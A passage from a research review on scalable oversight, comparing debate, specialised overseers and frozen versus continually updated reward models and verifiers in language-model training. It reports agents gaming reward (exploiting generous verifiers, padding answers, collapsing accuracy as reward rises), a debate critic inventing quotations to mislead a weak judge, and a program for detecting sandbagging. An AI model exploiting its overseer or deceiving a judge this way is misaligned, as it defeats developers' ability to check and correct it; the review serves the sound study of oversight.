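None of these models had been trained to win the debate, and training could change what critics do. In the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the same model learned to play both solver and critic, while the judge stayed frozen. The judge evaluated each solution eight times. If six verdicts favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25, so the critic could do well only by getting solutions rejected.

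With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up instead of collapsing. The solver peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for an agent trained with an answer key. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the peak accuracy lost by training with the frozen judge instead of an answer key. (This differs from the PGR of Burns and colleagues, which uses the weak model's own score as the starting point, not the score of an agent trained by the weak judge.) The gain in peak accuracy is modest, but staying near the peak matters a good deal when there is no answer key, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

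The researchers then weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A single critique now protected the judge less well, but adding a reply from the solver brought the solver's accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. More debate could therefore make up for some of the judge's weakness.

The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer to get these results. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training will lead to this sort of behaviour by default. The critic also invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question when it faced the weakened judge, which often believed it. These results all come from mathematics, where a false objection is easier to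 expose than in a dispute about economic policy, for example.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known technologies, after giving about half of the judges a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no real difference. The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

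It is also unclear whether the truth will keep its advantage as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides contrary evidence, though its models tried to persuade a person and did not debate each other. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answer, and the truth had a smaller advantage when a model was arguing than when a person was. In a debate, an opponent may make up for this, but an overseer that is far behind its agent will often have little confidence in its own answer.

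Debate therefore allows a less able judge, provided that another part of the oversight is as able as the agent. In the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, that part was the critic, and the judge could stay frozen and weak. But when the critic was also frozen in preliminary runs, debate did no better than the judge alone, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

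### Overseers trained only for oversight

Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, has a different objection to premise 1. It holds that an overseer does not need to be broadly capable if it is very good at oversight. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) argues that specialised overseers can keep pace with rapidly improving agents by training on vast amounts of safety-relevant data.

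Oversight is well suited to this because data is easy to produce. A developer can run a model as often as needed and record its behaviour, and a bad behaviour that is hard to find may be fairly easy to confirm. Transluce has used reinforcement learning to train "investigator" models that search for situations in which another model shows a specified behaviour. One found a conversation with a simulated depressed user in which a Qwen model encouraged self-harm, a response too rare to turn up in ordinary testing.

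Some evidence suggests that specialisation can make up for size. In 2024 Transluce trained a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to describe what activates individual neurons in a language model. It did better than GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times as large. Transluce scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's recorded activity, so the training did not depend on anyone's opinion of the descriptions, although a model did have to turn each one into predictions.

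Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes doing this on a much larger scale. The overseer would train on the results of experiments on the agent, each written as a short program. One example tests for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The program takes a description of a kind of task, generates 20 tasks that fit it, and gives each to the agent twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. The program then reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

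The overseer learns to predict any part of such a record from the rest. For example, it might see the program and the result "true" and have to predict the description of the tasks. Once it can do this well, a developer can ask it which kinds of task the agent sandbags on, then run the program to check the answer. Transluce proposes about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each. That would make a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens, about as much text as developers use to pretrain models with tens of billions of weights.

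This is still a plan, and nobody has shown that an overseer trained this way can keep up with a much more capable agent. Transluce argues that the training data cannot be wrong because it comes from actually running the programs. This is true of what the programs report, but in the sandbagging example the report depends on ratings from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. If the agent holds back in ways that Qwen3-32B does not notice, the program will correctly report that the ratings did not drop, and the overseer will learn that the agent does not sandbag. So although the overseer no longer needs to be as capable as the agent, the rating model may need to be.

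The records also describe the agent as it was when the experiments ran. Specialisation may make the overseer smaller and cheaper, but if a developer uses it during training, the agent will keep changing, and somebody will have to repeat at least some of the experiments and retrain the overseer on the results. Knowing a lot about how an agent behaves also would not necessarily help an overseer decide whether the agent's proof is valid.

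### How much ability the overseer needs

Premise 1 is false if it refers to general ability. A judge that could solve one puzzle in eight became a better judge of a model that could solve five in eight, and a small specialised model did better than a large general one. A weaker version is harder to dispute:

An overseer, with whatever critics, tools and sources it has, must be able to tell good work from bad among the outputs that training leads the agent to produce.

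This allows the judge to be weak, as long as something else supplies the missing skill and the judge can use it. The standard also changes as the agent learns. The frozen judge that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used without a critic could assess the agent's early solutions well enough to improve them, but it failed on later ones, which the agent had learned to write because they got past the judge. An overseer that does well on a sample of the agent's current outputs may therefore fail on later ones.

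If this version replaces the original, the four premises support a more modest conclusion. Some part of the oversight has to improve as the agent does, but that part need not be the judge or match the agent's general ability. How soon a developer has to make that improvement depends mostly on how quickly training finds the mistakes of a fixed overseer (premise 2).

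## Freezing the overseer or updating it: what the experiments show

Premises 2 and 3 imply that a frozen overseer will work for a while and then fail, as the frozen judge did when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained an agent against it without a critic. One failure does not establish how soon this usually happens, or whether updating the overseer would have prevented it. Researchers can investigate both questions by comparing the results of training the same agent against a frozen overseer and against one that keeps learning.

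### An early test with games and robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared a reward model that kept learning during the agent's training with one that stopped early. For this test they replaced the human raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so neither reward model learned from mistaken labels. Both received about the same number of labels, 700 for the simulated robots and 5,500 for the Atari games.

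The reward model that stopped learning early did poorly. In Pong, the agent learned only to avoid losing points and could keep the ball in play for extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers attribute this to the agent meeting different situations as it learns. The first clips come from an untrained agent that moves at random, and a reward model fitted to them captures only part of what makes play good. Once the agent improves, it mostly meets situations that those clips hardly cover.

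The frozen reward model therefore failed because its labels, though perfect, described the wrong situations. Updating the model did not require labels at a constant rate. As training went on, the researchers supplied fewer labels per step, about half as many each time the total number of steps doubled.

However, these reward models started with no knowledge of anything outside the game. A language model has broad knowledge from pretraining, so it might keep judging unfamiliar behaviour accurately for much longer after being frozen as the overseer.

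### How long a frozen verifier lasts

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents against two frozen language-model verifiers of different quality. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and it answered open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. The verifier decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. For example, if the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the verifier credits the first two criteria, the reward is 0.8. If the answer actually met only the first, the correct reward is 0.5.

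The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. A panel of three stronger models judged the same answers by the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. On answers the agent wrote before training, the weak verifier wrongly marked about 10% of the criteria as met in medicine and 20% in science, judging by the panel's majority vote. The strong verifier wrongly marked about 5% as met in each.

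The weak verifier's scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the agent trained against the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The agent trained against the strong verifier was still improving when the run ended with a score of 0.316.

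Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the verifier the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, even though some rise is likely in any long run, because once the agent meets most of the criteria it can really meet, most of the credit left to gain is mistaken. Across all the runs, the weak verifier gave about seven times as much mistaken credit as the strong one, although it had made such mistakes only two to four times as often before training.

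A good frozen overseer can therefore last for a whole run, while a poor one may fail partway through. Training made mistakes more common but hardly changed the kinds of mistake, which were much the same for both verifiers. In about a third of cases, the verifier credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In most of the rest, it credited an answer that was on the right topic but never made the required point.

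This pattern supports premise 2, that training finds errors the overseer already makes, more than the idea that the agent becomes too capable for its overseer. Agent size also made little difference. When the researchers repeated the medical run against the weak verifier with agents of 14 and 32 billion weights, the share of mistaken new credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

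Instead of updating the overseer, one can stop training before the agent gets ahead of it. The weak verifier's score could not show when to stop, because it was still rising at the end of the run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the agent's own probabilities. They showed the agent the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable the same answers were when the agent could not see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the agent learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

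A verifier can also apply the rubric well and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong verifier, panel members preferred the trained agent's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained agent's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Updating the verifier to apply these rubrics more accurately would not fix that imbalance.

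This study kept all its verifiers frozen, so it can't show whether updating the weak one would have helped as much as replacing it with the strong one. The researchers also ran each combination of agent, field and verifier only once.

### Which errors an agent exploits

An overseer's overall error rate is a poor guide to how it will hold up in training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task whose true score they could compute exactly. The agent, a model with 4 billion weights, had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program's decision depended on ten features of the request, such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features settled each decision. A good explanation cites those features and no others.

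The researchers trained the agent for 150 steps against the exact verifier, and then against a series of frozen verifiers with different flaws. Training against the exact verifier raised the agent's true score from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

The agent learned to exploit the verifiers that gave too much credit. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing nearly every feature always passes that check, and the agent learned to do this, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another checked whether the agent had found the relevant features but did not penalise irrelevant ones. Its score reached 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692.

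Other flaws had different effects:

- A verifier that checked only whether the agent had named the right decision gave nearly every answer full marks. Since the agent learns only from differences in scores, it learned nothing on 137 of the 150 steps.
- A verifier that randomly misread 5% of the features did little harm, and the true score reached 0.821. When it misread 15%, the score fell to 0.678.
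- A verifier that used an outdated version of the access rules, with one rule missing, did no measurable harm. It scored good explanations too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and the true score reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs.

The most important errors are therefore those where the overseer ranks a bad answer above a good one and the agent can learn to produce that kind of bad answer. Per ranking error, verifiers that were too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that were too harsh. Generous verifiers also did more damage per error in a second implementation, but the size of the difference was very uncertain. The verifier that checked only whether the citations were sufficient did some harm in all ten repeat runs, but always less than half as much as in the original experiment, and the researchers could not find out why.

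One of the repeat runs supports the idea that agents outgrow their overseers. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing to the over-generous verifier when it started training at a true score of 0.672. When more preparation raised its starting score to 0.764, it lost 0.087 to the same verifier. The more capable agent exploited the unchanged overseer more, although this is a single comparison between small models.

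Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of when exploitation takes over. They assume a frozen verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers that it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then:

share of correct answers = p(1 − q)

Training raises p but puts no direct pressure on q. Suppose the verifier at first accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 80%, and 60% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, but only 32% of answers are now correct. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

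p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers. Exploitation can reinforce itself because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so the more common they become, the more each update favors them. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

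The researchers also tested a language model with half a billion weights on replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were right. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This is an extreme case by design, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples, 30% of which were errors of this kind.

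Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. If two tasks have the same verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other, their training records, including all the answers, verdicts and weights, have the same statistical distribution. This matters for any plan to update an overseer, because detecting such errors requires some other information about correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues' stopping signal did well without a panel, but it relied on the agent's own understanding of the rubric, which is not guaranteed.

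An overseer that retrains only on its own past verdicts has the same problem, so updating helps only if it brings in new information. A modest amount can be enough. Moya and colleagues kept the verifier frozen but checked a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to steer the agent's updates. The agent got 95.2% of its final answers right.

### Updating a reward model at every step

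*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison between a frozen and an updated overseer. The agents were two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned to solve mathematics problems. The overseer was a reward model with 1.5 billion weights. It scored each of the agents' solutions between 0 and 1, using the problem and the correct answer.

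The reward model was meant to recognise correct solutions that a program called Math-Verify misses. Math-Verify extracts the agent's final answer and compares it with an answer key. It rarely accepts a wrong solution: on a test called VerifyBench, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%). But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions (63%), missing many that stated the answer in an unexpected form.

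Hong and colleagues first trained the reward model on solutions that 11 language models wrote to problems from seven datasets. Math-Verify and another language model each labelled every solution, and the researchers kept the 58,700 on which the two agreed. The finished reward model judged 89.42% of VerifyBench correctly, compared with 79.93% for the rule.

Each step of joint training then has two stages. In the first, the agent writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the training program updates the agent to make the higher-scoring solutions more likely. In the second, it updates the reward model as follows:

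1. The rule picks out the agent's correct solutions, and the program chooses one at random.
2. An assistant model, which is a copy of the agent's starting model, rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer.
3. The rule checks the rewritten solution. If the rule still accepts it, the assistant tries again.
4. The program adjusts the reward model to widen the difference between its scores for the two solutions.

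If the program can't make a valid pair for a problem, it skips that problem. The loss that it reduces in step 4 is

loss = −log σ(R(correct) − R(altered)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

R is the reward model's score before conversion to the range from 0 to 1. This is the same rule that Christiano and colleagues used to learn from human preferences, with the correct solution always preferred. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 higher.

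The rule works well for choosing the correct solutions, because nearly everything it accepts is right. It is less reliable for checking that the altered ones are wrong, because more than a quarter of the VerifyBench solutions it rejected were correct. Ensuring that the altered solutions are wrong therefore depends mostly on the instruction to the assistant to introduce an error.

For the Qwen agent, the percentages of problems solved were:

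| | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Math Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.10 | 84.60 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 39.33 |
| Trained with the rule alone | 76.44 | 87.26 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 42.83 |
| Trained with the frozen reward model | 30.78 | 72.04 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 11.89 |
| Trained with the updated reward model | 77.02 | 87.65 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 44.17 |

With the reward model frozen, the agent became far worse than before training. Its accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps, just as its reward jumped to nearly 1. With the reward model updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the agent improved on all five tests. The Llama agent showed the same pattern. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 50.39 to 36.32 with the frozen reward model and rose to 57.14 with the updated one.

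This is strong evidence that updating can prevent a collapse, but it does not show that every fixed overseer fails. The rule never changed during training, yet the agents trained with it averaged only about half a percentage point below those trained with the updated reward model. The rule was also less accurate on VerifyBench than the frozen reward model that failed. However, it mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, which wastes some of the training signal but gives the agent little to exploit. These results fit what Arunkumar and colleagues found about generous and harsh verifiers.

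The updated reward model also depended on the rule for its labels, and the rule required an answer key. The experiment shows how to turn a narrow but reliable check into a more flexible overseer, but not what to do when there is no such check.

### Training a verifier on the agent's latest work

Li and colleagues trained one model both to write solutions and to check them, without an answer key. When they stopped updating the verifier, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition, was 9.8% instead of 18.2%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right was 28.8% instead of 47.0%. Scores were lower on all five benchmarks compared.

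The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 0.35 during training, while the updated verifier's fell to a very low level. Li and colleagues think this happened because the agent kept improving while the frozen verifier stayed at the original model's level. Part of the updated verifier's improvement came simply from learning to give its verdict in the required format.

Worse oversight may also not be the only cause of the lower accuracy. When one model does both jobs, practice at checking can make it better at solving. *V1* provides evidence of this. Its reward for solving came from running the code against tests, not from the verifier, yet a model that also practised checking solved 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points more problems on three coding benchmarks than one trained only to solve. Both models made the same total number of attempts in training, but the first spent half of them on checking.

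The same paper isolates the effect of keeping the verifier's training data current by comparing a model that checked its current solutions with one that checked older solutions. The original model wrote the older solutions before training began, eight per problem. Both models practised checking throughout training, so the better results of the model that checked current solutions suggest that fresh examples help beyond the benefit of more practice. But the verifier never set the agent's reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether fresh examples prevent reward hacking.

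Updating both roles created new ways for training to go wrong. In *V1*, the verifier scored each solution, and its reward depended on how close that score was to the truth. It learned to give middling scores, which were never badly wrong but useless for telling solutions apart. The researchers fixed this by giving no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. When both solutions in a pair could be wrong, the model could also earn the checking reward by writing empty solutions that were easy to reject, so the researchers used only pairs with at least one correct solution.

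*RL Tango* (2025) describes a similar problem with separate models. Its method alternates between updating the agent for a number of training steps and updating the verifier for a number of training steps. The verifier writes a judgment of each step in a solution and a verdict on the whole, and it is rewarded mainly when that verdict matches the answer key. Early in training most solutions were wrong, so the verifier soon learned to reject everything. To counter this, the researchers gave more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was less common.

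The agent in *RL Tango* received rewards for the right final answer and for steps that the verifier approved. On five competition-level mathematics benchmarks, it scored on average 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than agents rewarded only for the final answer. Those agents had no verifier judging their steps, so the comparison shows the value of having one but not how much of the gain came from updating it. *RL Tango* also argues that if either model falls far behind, it will hold the other back.

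### Up to date or more able

There are two possible reasons why an updated overseer does better. It may learn what the agent's current work looks like and what mistakes it makes. Or it may become more capable, so that it would also be better at judging another agent's work. Premise 4 assumes that simultaneous training keeps the overseer as capable as the agent, but an overseer could stay useful without becoming more capable.

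Testing the overseer on solutions by other models can help show whether it is becoming more able or only staying up to date with its agent. If it is becoming more able, its accuracy on that test should rise. Otherwise, its accuracy may stay flat even as it continues to judge its own agent well. Hong and colleagues tested their reward model on VerifyBench throughout joint training. Its accuracy started at 89.42% and stayed near 89.7%, varying by less than half a point. The frozen copy was therefore almost as accurate on this test as the updated one, yet the agent trained against the frozen copy collapsed. Updating seems to have helped by keeping the reward model up to date with its agent.

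The 2017 experiment supports the same conclusion, because both reward models received the same number of perfect labels but at different times. The comparison in *V1* between current and older solutions also supports it. Li and colleagues' result is more ambiguous than their explanation suggests. The verifier's weights did not change, so its rising error rate must come from a change in the solutions. They may have become harder to judge, or just different from those the verifier handled well.

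The overseer's ability still matters, because the strong frozen verifier in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues lasted longer than the weak one without learning anything about the agent. Simultaneous training can also increase that ability. After training, the 7-billion-weight verifier in *RL Tango* was better than a 72-billion-weight model at finding wrong steps in the hardest problems of ProcessBench, a separate test.

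A more capable reward model may also have had little advantage in the *Cooper* experiment, because it was given the correct answer and mostly had to recognise whether the agent's final answer was equivalent. A verifier that has to find a subtle gap in a proof without an answer key needs more mathematical skill, and seeing many recent proofs by the same agent might not supply it.

A more direct test would be to freeze the overseer at the end of joint training and train a new agent against it from scratch. If the overseer had become more capable, it should resist exploitation for longer than the original version did when frozen. If it had only adapted to its first agent, the new agent might exploit it just as quickly.

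If an overseer only needs to be kept up to date, a small one might supervise a larger agent, and the gap in general ability would not have to close. But the developer would have to keep supplying accurate judgments of the agent's latest work. In the experiments with updated overseers, those judgments usually came from a game score, an answer key or software tests. Accurate judgments become harder to get as the agent's work moves beyond what the overseer can judge.

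The experiments that updated an overseer during language-model training used agents with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights and trained them mostly on mathematics or code. A much more capable agent working for hours on an open-ended task could change its behaviour in more ways between updates, and fewer of those changes would show up in a final answer that a program can check. The overseer might need considerable ability to keep up with such an agent.

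## Where the overseer's own training labels come from

To improve an overseer, a developer has to find out which of its judgments were wrong, and without an answer key, an expert usually has to check them. The developer can generate new proofs as fast as its computers allow, but the proofs with the subtlest flaws, which the overseer most needs to learn from, take the longest to label. The supply of correct labels therefore eventually limits how far the two models can improve together.

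The source of the labels matters as well as their number. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) trained an agent against a reward model and measured the agent's true score by running the code it wrote. With the reward model frozen, the scores it gave the agent rose while the true score fell by 90%. When the researchers kept refitting the reward model to the results of running a tenth of the code, the true score ended up six times as high as with the frozen model. Refitting it to the same number of verdicts from a language-model judge worked less well.

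They also compared ways of choosing which programs to label. In a synthetic programming task, 150 labels on the programs the verifier currently rated highest improved it more than 1,500 labels on random programs did. The advantage did not carry over to real code, where the verifier was too weak for its top choices to be informative.

### Starting from expert scores

The training of DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues described in November 2025, began with expert labels and ended without them. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a random sample of these proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to predict the scores, with this reward:

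reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the verifier's output contains a list of problems and a score, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0 and the verifier scores it 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, not on the reasons for it. A verifier could get the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaw it cites isn't there. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found that language models often reject flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. They had 11 models judge 888 proofs in which experts had marked the errors. When a verdict counted only if the model's reasons also agreed with the expert's, the share of flawed proofs that the models correctly rejected fell by 12.3 points on average.

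Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticisms. Experts rated some of the verifier's analyses on whether the reported problems existed and justified the verifier's score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier lost its reward if it invented a flaw, even when its score was right. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before.

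The meta-verifier produced those two quality figures, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. Other evidence on the method is mixed. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) rewarded a verifier for criticisms that GPT-5.2 rated highly, but this did little to help an agent correct its solutions. When Kong and colleagues rewarded a verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict, however, it caught 72.1% of the flawed proofs in a small test set instead of 67.3%. Their meta-verifier was given an expert's analysis of each proof and GPT-5.2 was not, which may explain the difference.

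### How the rounds alternate

With the verifier trained, Shao and colleagues used it to train the agent. They had noticed that the agent tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore made it write an assessment after each proof, in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)

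The verifier supplies the proof score. The assessment score is high if the agent's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and meta-verification confirms that its reasons are sound. An agent that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof is worthless, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the agent has an incentive to admit failures but a much stronger one to write correct proofs.

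Each round trains the verifier first. The agent then starts from the verifier's weights and learns to write proofs. To make the next round's verifier, the researchers fine-tune a model on selected outputs from both the verifier and the agent. The improved agent writes harder proofs, which are good training examples for the verifier once they have correct labels.

At first, people supplied the labels with the verifier's help. The researchers ran the verifier several times on each proof and gave its criticisms to the experts as leads. They noticed that more readings made it likelier that at least one would catch a real flaw, and that confirming a reported flaw was easier than finding one. They turned these two observations into an automatic rule:

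1. The verifier analyses the proof n times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the model makes m checks of whether the problem is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the label is 1. In any other case, the program discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

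In the last two rounds, this rule replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but don't say how often.

Given a large amount of computing, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and reached gold-medal level at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's grading. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and when the model did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real flaw in its proof. Undetectable flaws therefore seem to have been uncommon on contest problems. But no comparison run used human labels throughout or a frozen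 verifier, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from the automatic labels.

### What repeated checking can and cannot find

Suppose a single analysis finds the flaw in a certain proof 30% of the time, and analyses are independent. With n = 8 and k = 2, and checks that always confirm a real flaw, the rule labels the proof as flawed when at least two analyses find the flaw (74% of cases), sets it aside when exactly one does (20%), and wrongly labels it correct when none do (0.7⁸, or about 6%). A verifier that usually misses the flaw can therefore produce labels that are mostly right, and training on them can teach it to find such flaws in a single analysis.

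Setting k at 2 instead of 1 makes the rule mark fewer sound proofs as flawed. Suppose 5% of analyses report a nonexistent flaw that also passes the checks. The rule would then mark 34% of sound proofs as flawed if it required one such analysis, and 6% if it required two.

If the verifier can never detect a flaw in a proof, running more than eight analyses doesn't help, because each one has zero probability of finding it. The m checks aren't run either, because they apply only to problems that some analysis has reported, so the rule labels the proof correct. The next round of training rewards the verifier for approving the proof, and the verifier then rewards the agent for writing similar ones. Both models learn the same mistake while continuing to agree with each other.

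An average detection rate doesn't show how many flaws the verifier never finds. If each analysis had an independent 30% chance of finding any given flaw, eight analyses would catch 94% of flaws. Suppose instead that the verifier finds half of the flaws 60% of the time and never finds the other half. The average is still 30%, but eight analyses catch only about 50% of flaws.

Real verifiers look more like this second case. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and accepted a proof only if all eight separate readings approved it. On 94 held-out proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs caught from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the readings had erred independently, they would have caught practically all the flawed proofs but accepted only 19% of the sound ones, so the eight readings of a proof must mostly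 have reached the same verdict.

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-CoE*, give a formula for this effect. If M verdicts each have error rate ε and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ε(1 − ε)/M × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

Averaging eight verdicts cuts the variance to an eighth if the verdicts are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, averaging eight reduces the variance only as much as 1.8 independent verdicts would, and adding more verdicts can't reduce it further than 2 independent ones would.

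A developer might make errors more independent by using different models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to the accurate ones. Learning good weights directly takes many labels, and using only 1% of them lowered accuracy by about 20% on average. The paper's method instead estimates most of what it needs from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, they will agree more often than chance only to the extent that both are accurate. With this method, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks by choosing among its own answers, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. But the estimate assumes independent errors, so if several verifiers share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, the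 method will tend to count their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

### Evidence the verifier does not already have

One source of new information is a correct solution to the same problem. Wu and Raghunathan found that a model often cannot find the error in a solution alone but can when it also sees a reference solution. They trained a verifier to give the same criticisms without the reference. The agent, Qwen3-8B, then revised its answers for up to 20 rounds on mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than a fifth of attempts. It reached 27.4% accuracy with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising while the agent's accuracy stalled. With a trained verifier half its size, the agent reached 26.4%. The method requires training problems that somebody has already solved.

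Formal proof is a second source of labels. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language, and a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. The weak point is the translation from ordinary mathematical writing. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates proofs into Lean and reports the result in plain language. On 137 proofs, the system seldom passed a flawed one, but it reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct ones. Like the answer-key rule that Hong and colleagues used, it was mostly wrong by being too harsh, which is less harmful than being too lenient. The formal statement may also differ from the intended one. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that testing translated statements with actual numbers revealed defects that a language model had missed when reading them. Expert review also found that some of the labels in the test data were wrong.

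People can also audit labels instead of assigning them all themselves. *ProofVerifier* (2026) estimates that labelling about 20,000 proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours. The researchers instead had language models assign the labels while people checked samples from each batch, which took under 100 hours. Labels in the accepted batches matched human judgment 94.3% of the time on average. The effect of the other 5.7% depends on whether the errors are scattered or mostly concern one kind of flaw.

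### When models agree on a wrong answer

A developer with none of these sources can still take labels from the agent's own answers. The agent answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the answers that match it. This works surprisingly well at first, even when the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and in ten attempts the agent answers 15 three times, 12 once, and gives six different wrong answers once each. The label is then 15. Training wrongly rewards three attempts and wrongly penalises one, but it correctly penalises the other six, so 60% of the rewards are right.

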